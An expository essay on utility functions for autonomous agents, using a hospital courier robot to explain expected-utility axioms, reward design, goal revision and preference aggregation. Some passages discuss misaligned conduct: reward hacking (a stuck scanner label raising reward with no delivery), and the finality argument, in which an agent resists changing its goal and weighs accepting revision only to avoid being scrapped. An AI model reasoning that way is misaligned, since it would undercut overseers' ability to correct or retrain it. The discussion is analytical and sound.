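# Whose utility an autonomous agent maximises, and how utilities follow from goals such as survival

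## What a utility function is and what it leaves open

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, such that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose when they cannot be sure of the result, and philosophers use them to ask how people ought to choose. Engineers build machines that compute such numbers and act on them. The common framework is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on the theory's rivals, describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to ends. Its rule fits on one line. For each action, multiply the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, add up the products, and choose the action with the largest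 sum:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The rule takes utilities as an input. A person choosing for herself can base them on her own wants, but a machine that works among people starts with no wants, so somebody has to decide which utilities it maximises.

### A courier robot in a hospital

An example of an autonomous agent is a hospital courier robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, runs on a battery and shares the corridors with people. It answers to the company that made it, the hospital that runs it, the nurses who wait for its deliveries and the patients who need the medicines.

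One such machine is Moxi, from the Texan company Diligent Robotics, which carries up to 70 pounds and finds its way through corridors and lifts, according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*. Its average task takes 20 to 26 minutes, according to company figures reported by the trade publication The Robot Report. Control over Moxi is already divided. In a case study from a Texas hospital, Diligent Robotics describes a planned pharmacy service in which the hospital, not the maker, decides which licensed nurses may unload restricted medicines.

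An *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. An *outcome* is everything that anyone concerned cares about in how a course of action turns out, including what happens along the way. A *preference* ranks one option above another, and an agent that ranks two options equally is *indifferent* between them. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Nearly everything the robot can do is a lottery, because a lift may be out of order or a trolley may block the corridor.

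People often confuse goals, utilities and rewards. A *goal* is a condition that an outcome either meets or doesn't, such as "the insulin reaches the ward by two o'clock". A *utility* is a number assigned to a whole outcome, so it can reflect near misses and side effects that a goal leaves out. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate. For example, a trainer might give a delivery robot one point per delivery and deduct a little for every minute on the road.

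Suppose a ward is waiting for insulin and the robot's battery is low. If the robot leaves at once, it has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of running flat in a corridor with the insulin on board. If it recharges first, it will certainly arrive, but half an hour late. Arriving on time is best, arriving late is second and never arriving is worst. If the utilities of these outcomes are 1, 0.85 and 0, leaving at once has an expected utility of 0.8 and recharging has 0.85, so the robot should recharge. Squaring the three utilities keeps their order but lowers the value of late delivery to about 0.72, so the robot should leave at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows the same reversal with a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities,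 which a ranking of certain outcomes does not provide.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Preferences between lotteries can determine the size of the gaps between utilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

*Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. LaValle (2020), in *Axioms of rationality*, part of a textbook on robot planning, puts this as "You must be able to make up your mind." Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the usual defence, which is that an agent has to act. A robot at a junction turns left, turns right or stands still, and each of these is a choice. But indifference is different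 from having no view. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) contrasts someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana, and so satisfies the axiom, with someone who cannot compare justice and mercy at all, and so does not.

*Transitivity* means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that an agent with a cycle in its preferences will pay to trade its way around the cycle and end up poorer than it began. Competition may therefore favour agents without such cycles.

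*Independence* requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose the hospital would rather have the robot load antibiotics than bandages, but there is a 30% chance that the lift is broken and the robot delivers nothing. That chance is the same whatever the robot loads, so the hospital should still prefer antibiotics.

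The remaining axiom, *continuity*, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. LaValle summarises this as "There is no heaven or hell", meaning that no outcome may be so good or so bad that the faintest chance of it outweighs everything else. For a hospital robot, let A be a punctual delivery, B a late one and C a patient knocked to the floor. Continuity implies that some chance of C, perhaps one in a billion, is small enough to accept for the sake of punctuality. A manager who insists that no chance is small enough has preferences the theorem doesn't cover, though letting the robot operate at all arguably means accepting some chance already.

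Given the four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M,

the agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if Σ L(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) × u(o),

where L(o) is the probability that L gives to outcome o. The converse also holds: anyone who maximises the expectation of some u obeys the axioms.

The proof assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every outcome in between has a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility. The 0.85 for late insulin means that the agent is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with an 85% chance of a punctual one and a 15% chance of none. By independence, such a gamble can replace each outcome in any lottery, so every lottery reduces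 to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome.

In this construction, a utility records preferences. It doesn't have to measure pleasure or satisfaction the way it did for Bentham and the classical utilitarians, so a robot can have a utility function without feeling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the function doesn't have to be selfish either. If someone prefers giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, giving has the higher utility for them.

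The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Replacing u by au + b, with a positive, changes no decision, but any other kind of replacement can change some. If we multiply the insulin utilities by 100 and subtract 50, recharging goes from 0.85 to 35 and leaving from 0.8 to 30, so recharging is still preferred. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but the wider of two temperature gaps is the same on both. It makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another, and there is no fixed way to convert a nurse's utilities into a patient's. Where health services need a common scale, they adopt one by convention. The quality-adjusted life year, which several countries use to decide which treatments to fund, gives a year of healthy life the value 1 and death the value 0, with negative numbers for anything worse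 than death.

Not everyone accepts the axioms. The 2022 Stanford article on rivals to expected utility lists infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the main difficulties for the theory. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up completeness and continuity in the design of safe systems. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, some harms outweigh any quantity of a lesser good. The instruction "Make as many deliveries as you can, but keep the expected number of collisions below this limit" sounds ordinary, but it is a constrained objective, and Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate both independence and continuity. A reckless plan that exceeds the limit by itself may fall within it when mixed with a very cautious one, and the mixture can then rank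 above a plan that was better than the reckless plan alone.

### Final states and whole histories

The proof does not depend on what the outcomes are. They can be *final states* (how things stand when the robot has finished) or *whole histories* (everything that happened from start to finish). *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates the theorem for histories. A function from histories to numbers can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the same four axioms.

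Choosing between a utility over final states and one over histories can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose the robot can reach a ward through the patients' day room or by a longer service corridor. Both routes get the medicines into the cupboard without hurting anyone. The day room route leaves the battery at 70% and the corridor leaves it at 60%, but four patients with drip stands have to move out of the robot's way in the day room. A utility over final states might give 100 points for a full cupboard and one point for each per cent of charge, so the day room scores 170 and the corridor 160. A utility over histories might also deduct 5 points for each person who has to move. The day room then scores 150 and the corridor still scores 160.

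An engineer could get the second ranking from a final-state utility by adding a counter of "people made to move today" to the robot's memory and treating it as part of the state. So the line between states and histories depends on what the description of a state includes. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) always defines preferences relative to a chosen system of states, and it allows the same plan for the future to have a different value after a traumatic past than after an elating one.

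Histories leave nothing out, but one drawback of using them as outcomes is that they make behaviour harder to criticise. Suppose a traveller pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. If only her final location counts, she has wasted two fares, but AI Impacts, a research group, observes that she may simply have wanted to go to Paris for a bit. When outcomes are histories, some utility function fits any behaviour, so *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* states its result only for final states, where an agent can fail to be a maximiser.

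The other cost is practical, and it explains how reward differs from utility. A designer with a utility over histories can always turn it into rewards by paying the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step brings. But whoever computes that payment may need to remember everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward based on the latest step alone is enough only if the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h with t in front of it is then

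u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

which is the familiar sum of discounted rewards. Sensible wishes can fail this test. Imagine that the robot makes two runs each night, past either the north or the south wards, and that the hospital wants it to alternate so that no ward loses sleep twice. After a north run, south is better, so by the fifth axiom south must be better in its own right. After a south run, north is better, so north must be better in its own right. No reward that looks only at the current run can encode the wish, although a utility over histories does so easily, and so does a reward once the robot keeps a note of its last route. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops the restriction altogether and studies agents that maximise general utility functions of their history.

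### Three questions

The theorem does not determine whose preferences the numbers should record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls its subject a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values and preferences are appropriate. The theorem applies equally well to the maker, the hospital, a nurse or a patient, and they may disagree. A patient who urgently needs the insulin might give late delivery a utility of 0.6, in which case the robot should leave at once. The maker, worried about the embarrassment of a dead robot blocking a corridor, might give it 0.95. The robot will be given someone's number either way. Poole and Mackworth warn that a society that avoids the uncomfortable conversation about utilities will find someone else's embedded in its AI tools.

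The theorem assumes an agent that already has a preference between every two lotteries, but no hospital has a list of such preferences. If people care about only twenty yes-or-no features of a delivery round, there are more than a million possible outcomes to value. Designers therefore have to ask people a manageable number of questions, or watch what people do, and fill in the rest by assumption.

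Hospitals give robots instructions such as "keep the ward supplied" or "stay operational". Each instruction divides outcomes into those that comply and those that do not. It does not specify how much risk to a passer-by a fuller cupboard is worth, or whether a robot that sits in its dock all day has stayed operational in the intended sense. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, treat statements of goals like these as incomplete specifications of preferences, which a designer can usually complete in more than one way. Many utility functions fit the same instruction, and the robot's route can depend on which one the designer chooses.

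## The designer's utility and the agent's own

Suppose a score captures exactly what a hospital wants from its courier robot each night, with points added for each punctual delivery and subtracted for each patient who has to step aside. A robot with limited time, memory or foresight can sometimes earn a higher score if its engineers design it to maximise something other than this score. After training, the robot may also pursue a goal that nobody chose.

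### Three functions that can come apart

The hospital's utility function, F, scores everything the robot did during the night. The engineers choose the step-by-step reward, R, that the robot learns from. The robot's *learned objective* is whatever its choices actually promote after training.

For a hospital delivery robot, F might count the medicines that nurses can reach when they need them. The engineers can't measure that directly, so R gives one point whenever the scanner on a ward cupboard reads a label. The robot trains on a floor where every cupboard stands next to a lift, and it learns to take its load to the nearest lift. On that floor, the same trips score well on F, R and the learned objective. On a floor with cupboards at the far end of the corridor, the robot may wait by the lift with its load undelivered. If a loose label sticks to the scanner, R can rise while the ward receives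 no medicine.

*The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis by Sorg (2011), treats the function that judges an agent (F) and the reward function that guides its behaviour (R) as two separate choices. Standard reinforcement learning uses one function for both. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, and not in the environment, as the usual diagrams show. A robot's reward likewise comes from a component that its engineers built and could have built differently.

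The learned objective can differ from R even when R is exactly right. A learning agent typically acts on estimates of how much reward will follow each action, and those estimates depend on where it has been. Singh and colleagues mapped the choices of one simulated agent that had spent its life moving between food and water. Its choices were sound along that route but mostly random in the parts of the grid it seldom visited. Watching an agent on familiar ground doesn't settle what its objective is, because any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. A claim about the objective has to predict what the agent will do somewhere new, and the same goes for claims about the preferences that researchers measure in language models.

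### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which reward an engineer should give to a particular agent, once F is settled. Their answer is

R\* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises E[F(h)],

where 𝓡 is the set of rewards the agent is able to compute, and h is the history of the agent's whole life when it learns from R in an environment drawn at random from some range. To find R\*, the engineer installs a candidate reward, lets the agent live out its life in many sampled environments, scores each life by F and takes the average. The engineer then does the same for the next candidate and keeps the best. The agent itself never needs to compute F. Its memory, learning method and lifespan stay the same throughout, so the answer is the best reward for this agent and not for agents in general.

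One candidate awards F as it accumulates, for example one point for each meal when F counts meals. If that candidate is in the set, R\* by definition does at least as well. This would be of little interest if the two always performed equally well, and the experiments measure the difference between them.

Singh, Lewis and Barto call F a fitness function because they had evolution in mind as the designer. The definition allows other designers, and Sorg restates the problem with an engineer in that role.

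### Too little time

The Hungry–Thirsty experiment resembles the courier's situation. A simulated agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. F counts only the steps on which the agent has just eaten. Drinking adds nothing to F, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Water therefore has the same role as the courier's battery charge, which delivers no medicine but makes delivery possible.

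Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards. The best one gave the agent 1.0 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. Being thirsty as well as hungry therefore added a penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the penalty was too large, the agent kept itself free of thirst but didn't eat often enough. Similarly, a courier given too large a bonus for a full battery would presumably stay in its dock.

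A penalty for thirst helps because the agent learns from it at once. An agent rewarded only for food has to discover that water is valuable through a long series of steps that happens to end in a meal. It could learn this eventually, but its life is finite, and F also includes the early period when it is still learning and eats little.

In the Boxes experiment, food sits in two closed boxes. The agent has to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step, and then holds food again. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, searched 54,000 rewards for this agent. The best reward gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open, and −0.05 for most hungry states, but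 only −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half open. That smaller penalty led the agent to play with the boxes during the foodless half of its life, so it was ready when food appeared. Rewards based on food alone are the same at every step of the first half, so they give the agent no reason to practise.

The same experiment also shows that R can differ from the learned objective. With the best food-based reward, R counted exactly what F counted, yet the agent mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close. In most of the environments, it would have eaten more by running between the two boxes.

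The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to get a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward at each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifespans between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time afterwards to benefit from it, so the best reward strongly favours eating worms and heavily penalises eating fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favours eating fish and penalises eating worms. An agent given the designer's own values, adjusted only by the best constant, didn't benefit from fishing until its lifespan reached about 40,000 steps.

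### Too little memory or foresight

An agent can lack information as well as time. In a foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues, a worm lies at the end of one of three short corridors, and the agent can't see it until it stands on the same square. Once the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans as though its current view were complete, and it keeps no record of where it has looked. It therefore expects food in places where it has eaten before and tends to get stuck.

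The researchers added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for taking an action in a place where the agent last took it c steps ago. The bonus is zero for an immediate repeat and approaches 1 for something the agent hasn't done in a long time. The best mixture put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on this kind of novelty. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the agents averaged

| What the agent pursued | Worms eaten |
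|---|---|
| Eating only (the same as F) | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Eating plus the novelty bonus | 408.7 |

The random agent is the fairer comparison, because an agent that eats one worm in its life sets a low standard. The agent with the novelty bonus still eats almost seven times as many worms as the random agent. The bonus makes up for the missing memory by sending the agent away from places it has just searched.

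Some engineers add reward bonuses of a special form that leaves the best policy unchanged. These bonuses can speed up learning, but they wouldn't help the forager. Getting stuck is the best policy under its faulty model, so a useful reward has to change which policy is best under that model.

Sorg then gave a similar agent full sight of the worm and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting position, the agent must look eight steps ahead to find any food. An agent that looks only three steps ahead often finds no food within that range, so it has no basis for choosing a direction. A novelty bonus gives it a reason to keep searching. The courier has the same problem if it plans ten minutes ahead and a delivery takes twenty, because leaving the pharmacy looks no better than standing still.

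### When the difference vanishes

In Sorg's planning experiment the advantage of a special reward disappears at a depth of eight, where the agent can always see its next meal. It also disappears at a depth of zero, because an agent that doesn't plan ignores its reward altogether. The general result compares expected scores on F:

limited agent pursuing F ≤ limited agent pursuing R\* ≤ unlimited agent pursuing F = unlimited agent pursuing its own R\*.

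The equality at the end holds because an unlimited agent that pursues F already behaves as well as possible by F, so no other reward can improve on it. Singh and colleagues say that a learning agent would need a long enough life, an unchanging environment, and a memory and learning method that guarantee it finds the best policy. Even then, its score over its whole life usually depends more on how fast it learns than on how good its final policy is.

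So F and R should differ only to the extent that the agent is limited, and a reward that suits a weak agent can be bad for a strong one. If Sorg's fish-averse agent received a longer life or a better planner but kept its old reward, it would get better at avoiding fish. An engineer who upgrades the courier's processor therefore has to reconsider its reward.

The searches also require many trials. Running 54,000 candidate rewards through simulated lives is feasible on a six-by-six grid, but a hospital could not set aside that many nights for testing. Sorg offers a less demanding method that adjusts the reward during a single life, using computation proportional to the agent's ordinary computation. All of this work assumes that F is known, and no choice of R can make up for something missing from F. Sorg mentions a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing,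 and then finds it driving on the hard shoulder.

### Goals from motivations

However well the engineers choose R, the courier pursues ends that other people gave it. Some computer scientists hold that such an agent isn't autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, reserve the word "autonomous" for agents that generate their own goals from *motivations*. A motivation is a standing desire or preference that doesn't derive from any other. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Unlike greed, that goal describes a state of the world.

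Luck and d'Inverno define an agent broadly, as anything that serves someone's goal. If a person puts a computer on a table, the table is that person's agent for holding it up. The table got its goal from the person, who may have got a goal from someone else, but this chain can't go on forever. In their account, it ends with autonomous agents, whose goals come from their own motivations.

In their formal model, each motivation has a kind, a strength and a marker that shows whether the strength is fixed or variable. The agent also has a stock of known goals and a function that scores the motivational effect of adopting any set of them. It adopts the set with the greatest effect and drops goals by a similar calculation. In the simplest version, the strongest motivation takes control. Suppose the courier has a fixed motivation to help, with strength 0.6, and a motivation to charge that rises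 from 0.1 to 0.9 as the battery drains. Once the motivation to charge passes 0.6, the robot adopts the goal of reaching its dock without being told to.

But somebody chose the 0.6, which determines how long a patient waits while the robot charges. In the model, motivations are fixed and innate, and goals come from a ready-made stock. The function that ranks sets of goals serves as a utility function, one level above the individual goals. A robot's "own" motivations are therefore ones its engineers installed, much as they might have installed R. The regress argument shows that goals must originate somewhere, but they could equally originate with the hospital.

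The definition still helps separate two meanings of autonomy. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe's *Autonomy* contrasts the ability to generate goals, which an agent either has or lacks, with independence from others, which comes in degrees. A courier robot that works all night without calling for help is highly independent, even if all its goals come from the pharmacy. A hospital probably wants the pharmacy to set those goals, because in Luck and d'Inverno's scheme, staff would have to negotiate with an autonomous courier or persuade it to adopt a goal.

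### Whether an agent would revise its final goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) sets a higher standard for autonomy than Luck and d'Inverno do. He holds that a fully autonomous agent can choose its final goal, meaning a goal that serves no further goal. He claims that a future AI with a general understanding of the world could be such an agent, but not that anyone can build one today.

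Totschnig's opponents include Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on the risks of advanced AI. They hold that a rational agent would keep its final goal, and Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. The agent judges every option by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. An agent with a new goal would do less for the old one, so the agent rejects the change. Suppose the courier robot's function counts deliveries, and the robot expects to make 30 tonight. If it rewrote the function to count hours in the dock, it would make none. The robot decides using the old function, which gives a score of 30 to keeping the function and 0 to rewriting it.

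This reasoning has an exception even if its assumptions hold. If the hospital will scrap the robot tomorrow unless it accepts a revised function, and the revised robot would still make 25 deliveries a night for a year, accepting the change scores higher under the old function than refusing it. Totschnig objects more fundamentally to the assumption that an agent's goal is independent of its beliefs about the world.

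He argues first that a goal's meaning depends on those beliefs. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, an immensely capable AI whose goal is to make paper clips converts the whole universe into them. But an AI might decide that an object is no longer a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it, and stop. More precise wording doesn't permanently fix a goal's meaning, because technical terms rest on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. Someone who received instructions today about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to work out what to do with them.

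This is a good argument about goals that an agent holds as concepts and interprets for itself, but it is weaker when a fixed mechanism computes the score. A counter that goes up by one with each scanned label will keep doing so whatever the robot comes to believe about labels, medicine or physics, although new beliefs may help the robot find new ways to raise the count. The drawback is that the counter measures scans rather than the medicines the hospital cares about.

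Totschnig considers his other argument incontrovertible. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, and so know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seem valid by the values it recognises. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

The argument moves too quickly from understanding to motivation. An AI could understand and explain that people regard a goal as empty without a supporting value, even if no part of its decision procedure checked for such support. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether grasping a reason is enough to move someone to act on it, and Totschnig's argument requires that it is enough for machines. He accuses his opponents of picturing future AI as a present-day computer program. Segerdahl (2022), writing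 on a research ethics blog, suspects that the debate has become a contest over which self-image to project onto future AI, and asks whether that is a sensible aim.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist and also rejects the finality argument, but for more practical reasons. Many AI systems don't maximise anything and only have goals to meet, such as having enough paper clips. Others settle for a good option they can find quickly, or choose a safe one with a lower expected utility. Even a maximiser relies on a model of the world, which can't be perfect because a perfect model would be as complex as the world. The maximiser could therefore change its own utility function by taking an action whose effects it failed to predict.

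The point about imperfect models is correct, but it doesn't support Totschnig's conclusion, because a courier that corrupts its own utility function during a botched software update hasn't decided anything about its goals. Agents that settle for "good enough" are a more serious problem for the finality argument. If the courier needs only 20 deliveries, any plan that achieves 20 will do, including one that rewrites its utility function afterwards. The courier has no reason either to make that change or to avoid it.

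Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about whether a fixed utility function rules out full autonomy. She imagines an agent whose fixed top-level aim is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips while people need them, then turns to something else when it judges that there are enough. Most people would call this agent autonomous even though its top-level aim never changes. Totschnig would presumably still disagree. This part of the dispute is about what "autonomous" means and makes no difference to what the machine does.

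The source of the agent's values matters more. Totschnig concludes that a general AI won't turn into a paper-clip monster and that people can't expect to keep it under control, because it will arrive at its values by itself. The first conclusion doesn't follow from his arguments, since an AI that is free to revise its goals could settle on a terrible one. Dennis points out that engineers already build values into machines from outside. One design for an autonomous weapon has an "ethical governor" that can veto targets under the laws of war, and another kind of system learns one reward for its task and a second for ethical constraints. At present such values mostly restrict how a machine pursues its goals, though Dennis sees no reason in principle why they couldn't also be used to select the goals. She argues that an AI might be both fully autonomous and friendly if people could state their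 values accurately and impose them in a way the agent can't alter.

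## Acting for several people whose preferences conflict

Suppose two hospital wards each need a delivery and a courier robot can reach only one in time. Option A is to go to intensive care, and option B is to go to surgery. Each ward's head nurse is a *principal*, meaning a person or body on whose behalf the robot acts. The intensive care nurse assigns a utility of 10 to A and 0 to B. The surgical nurse assigns 0 to A and 6 to B. The robot needs one utility function that takes account of both nurses' preferences. Economists call combining several sets of preferences into one *aggregation*.

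### Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest method is to add the utilities. A scores 10 and B scores 6, so the robot goes to intensive care. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three assumptions:

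1. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each person's own ranking obeys them too.
3. If everyone finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, then L is at least as good overall. If someone also strictly prefers L, then L is better overall.

The third assumption is a *Pareto condition*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Given all three, the overall ranking maximises the expectation of

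U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o),

where uᵢ is person i's utility function and the weights wᵢ are positive.

The proof uses the third assumption, by which two lotteries that give both nurses the same expected utilities are equally good overall. Overall utility can therefore depend only on the nurses' utilities. If the robot tosses a coin between two outcomes, each nurse's expected utility is the average of her utilities for those outcomes, and the overall utility of the toss must also be the average of the two overall utilities. Only a weighted sum of the nurses' utilities, perhaps with a constant added, has this property. Multiplying their utilities, for example, would give 0 for A and 0 for B, but 5 × 3 = 15 for a coin toss between them, instead of the average, 0.

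Critics have attacked the first and third assumptions. Suppose one dose is left and two patients have the same claim to it. On Harsanyi's account, tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer, so the overall ranking shouldn't have to obey the independence axiom. A defender of the axiom can reply that the description of the outcome should include the fairness of the toss, which is possible when utility is defined over whole histories.

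The Pareto condition conflicts with a concern for equality. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two patients both recover or both stay ill, and another decides which one of them recovers. Each patient has an even chance of recovery either way, so under the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first, because the patients end up equally well off whichever way the coin lands.

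### The missing weights

Harsanyi's three assumptions don't determine where to send the robot, because they don't fix how much weight each nurse's utility gets. Suppose the surgical nurse doubles her scale, so that A is worth 0 and B is worth 12. Her preferences haven't changed, but B now has the higher total. On the original scales, the robot should choose A when 10w₁ is greater than 6w₂, that is, when the surgical nurse's weight is less than 5/3 of the intensive care nurse's. The assumptions allow ratios above and below 5/3. Greaves accepts this objection and concludes that Harsanyi's theorems support weighted utilitarianism at most.

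A separate dispute concerns what the numbers measure. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, an introduction to the subject, reports what the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", that a sum of utilities supports utilitarianism only if utilities track well-being. A nurse who assigns late insulin a utility of 0.85 might think it nearly as good as insulin given on time, or she might dislike gambling. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi never connected utility to well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't pick out one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to make them precise with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. She regards the whole dispute as semantic.

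For a robot's designers, deciding how to weight people's preferences is harder than deciding whether those preferences measure well-being. They can leave the question about well-being open, but the robot can't serve two conflicting preferences without some way to weigh one against the other.

### Ways to compare people's scales

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes between comparing differences in utility and comparing levels. Adding utilities requires a common unit, so that one nurse's gain can offset another's loss, but the zero points don't matter. The philosopher John Rawls favoured the *maximin* rule, which picks the option that is best for the worst-off person and so requires comparable levels. Maximin therefore doesn't avoid the problem of comparison. In the two-nurse case, the lowest utility is 0 under both options, so maximin ranks them equally. If we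 add 1 to all the surgical nurse's utilities, it picks A, and if we add 1 to all the intensive care nurse's instead, it picks B.

Harsanyi's own method starts from ordinary sympathy. When people decide which friend should get a spare concert ticket, they estimate who would enjoy it most. He describes this with an *extended utility function* V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), in which Aᵢ is person i's situation and Rᵢ lists the traits that shape i's tastes, such as upbringing and genetic make-up. V is the same for everyone, so its values can be compared between people. But nobody knows V, and Harsanyi admits that people have only rough personal estimates of it, which are worst for those whose background differs from their own. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that such comparisons have no scientific meaning. Harsanyi's answer, that a judgement can be unreliable without being meaningless, seems right.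 But a robot's designer still has to choose whose estimate the robot uses, and the surgical nurse may reasonably ask why it should be the designer's.

Harsanyi also proposed an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each person affected. That gives everyone equal weight, but the observer still has to compare being one nurse on a bad night with being the other, and two observers might compare them differently.

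Another approach is to compare people's utilities using a natural unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If every such increase counts as one unit, people's scales become comparable. But someone who notices smaller changes in happiness then gets more units from the same improvement. The method also measures happiness rather than preferences, and a nurse's preference about where insulin goes may have little to do with how happy she feels.

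A more mechanical solution gives each person's worst option the value 0 and the best option the value 1. A and B then tie, because each is worth 1 to one nurse and 0 to the other. This method treats someone who barely cares the same as someone whose patient may die. It also makes the result depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose we add option C, in which the robot spills acid in the intensive care ward. The intensive care nurse rates C at −10 and the surgical nurse rates it at 0. On the intensive care nurse's new scale, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, because B is now halfway between her best and worst options. The surgical nurse's values for A and B are still 0 and 1, so B wins by 1.5 to 1. Giving each person's utilities the same variance instead of the same range has a similar weakness, because variance also depends on which options are listed.

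John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 needs no common unit. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. If the robot chooses A with probability p and no agreement is worth 0 to both nurses, the product is 10p × 6(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, so the robot tosses a coin. Doubling a nurse's scale doubles the product for every p and leaves the best p unchanged. However, ranking the toss above both A and B breaks the independence axiom, and the result depends on what each side could get without an agreement. If the surgical ward can send a porter, which is worth 3 to its nurse, the best p falls to a quarter, and intensive care gets fewer deliveries because surgery needs the robot less.

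A hospital could also ask the people concerned what the weights should be and average their answers, but it would then have to decide whom to ask and how much each answer counts. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people should settle such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That seems sensible, though the council would also need a rule for combining its members' votes.

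### Different discount rates

Even if the hospital has settled on equal weights, they may not stay equal over time if people discount future rewards differently. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose management has a discount factor of 0.9 and a nurse has one of 0.5. A reward five steps away keeps 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of its value for management and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, for the nurse. Weights that start out equal therefore shift to about 19 to 1 in management's favour after five steps, and about 357 to 1 after ten.

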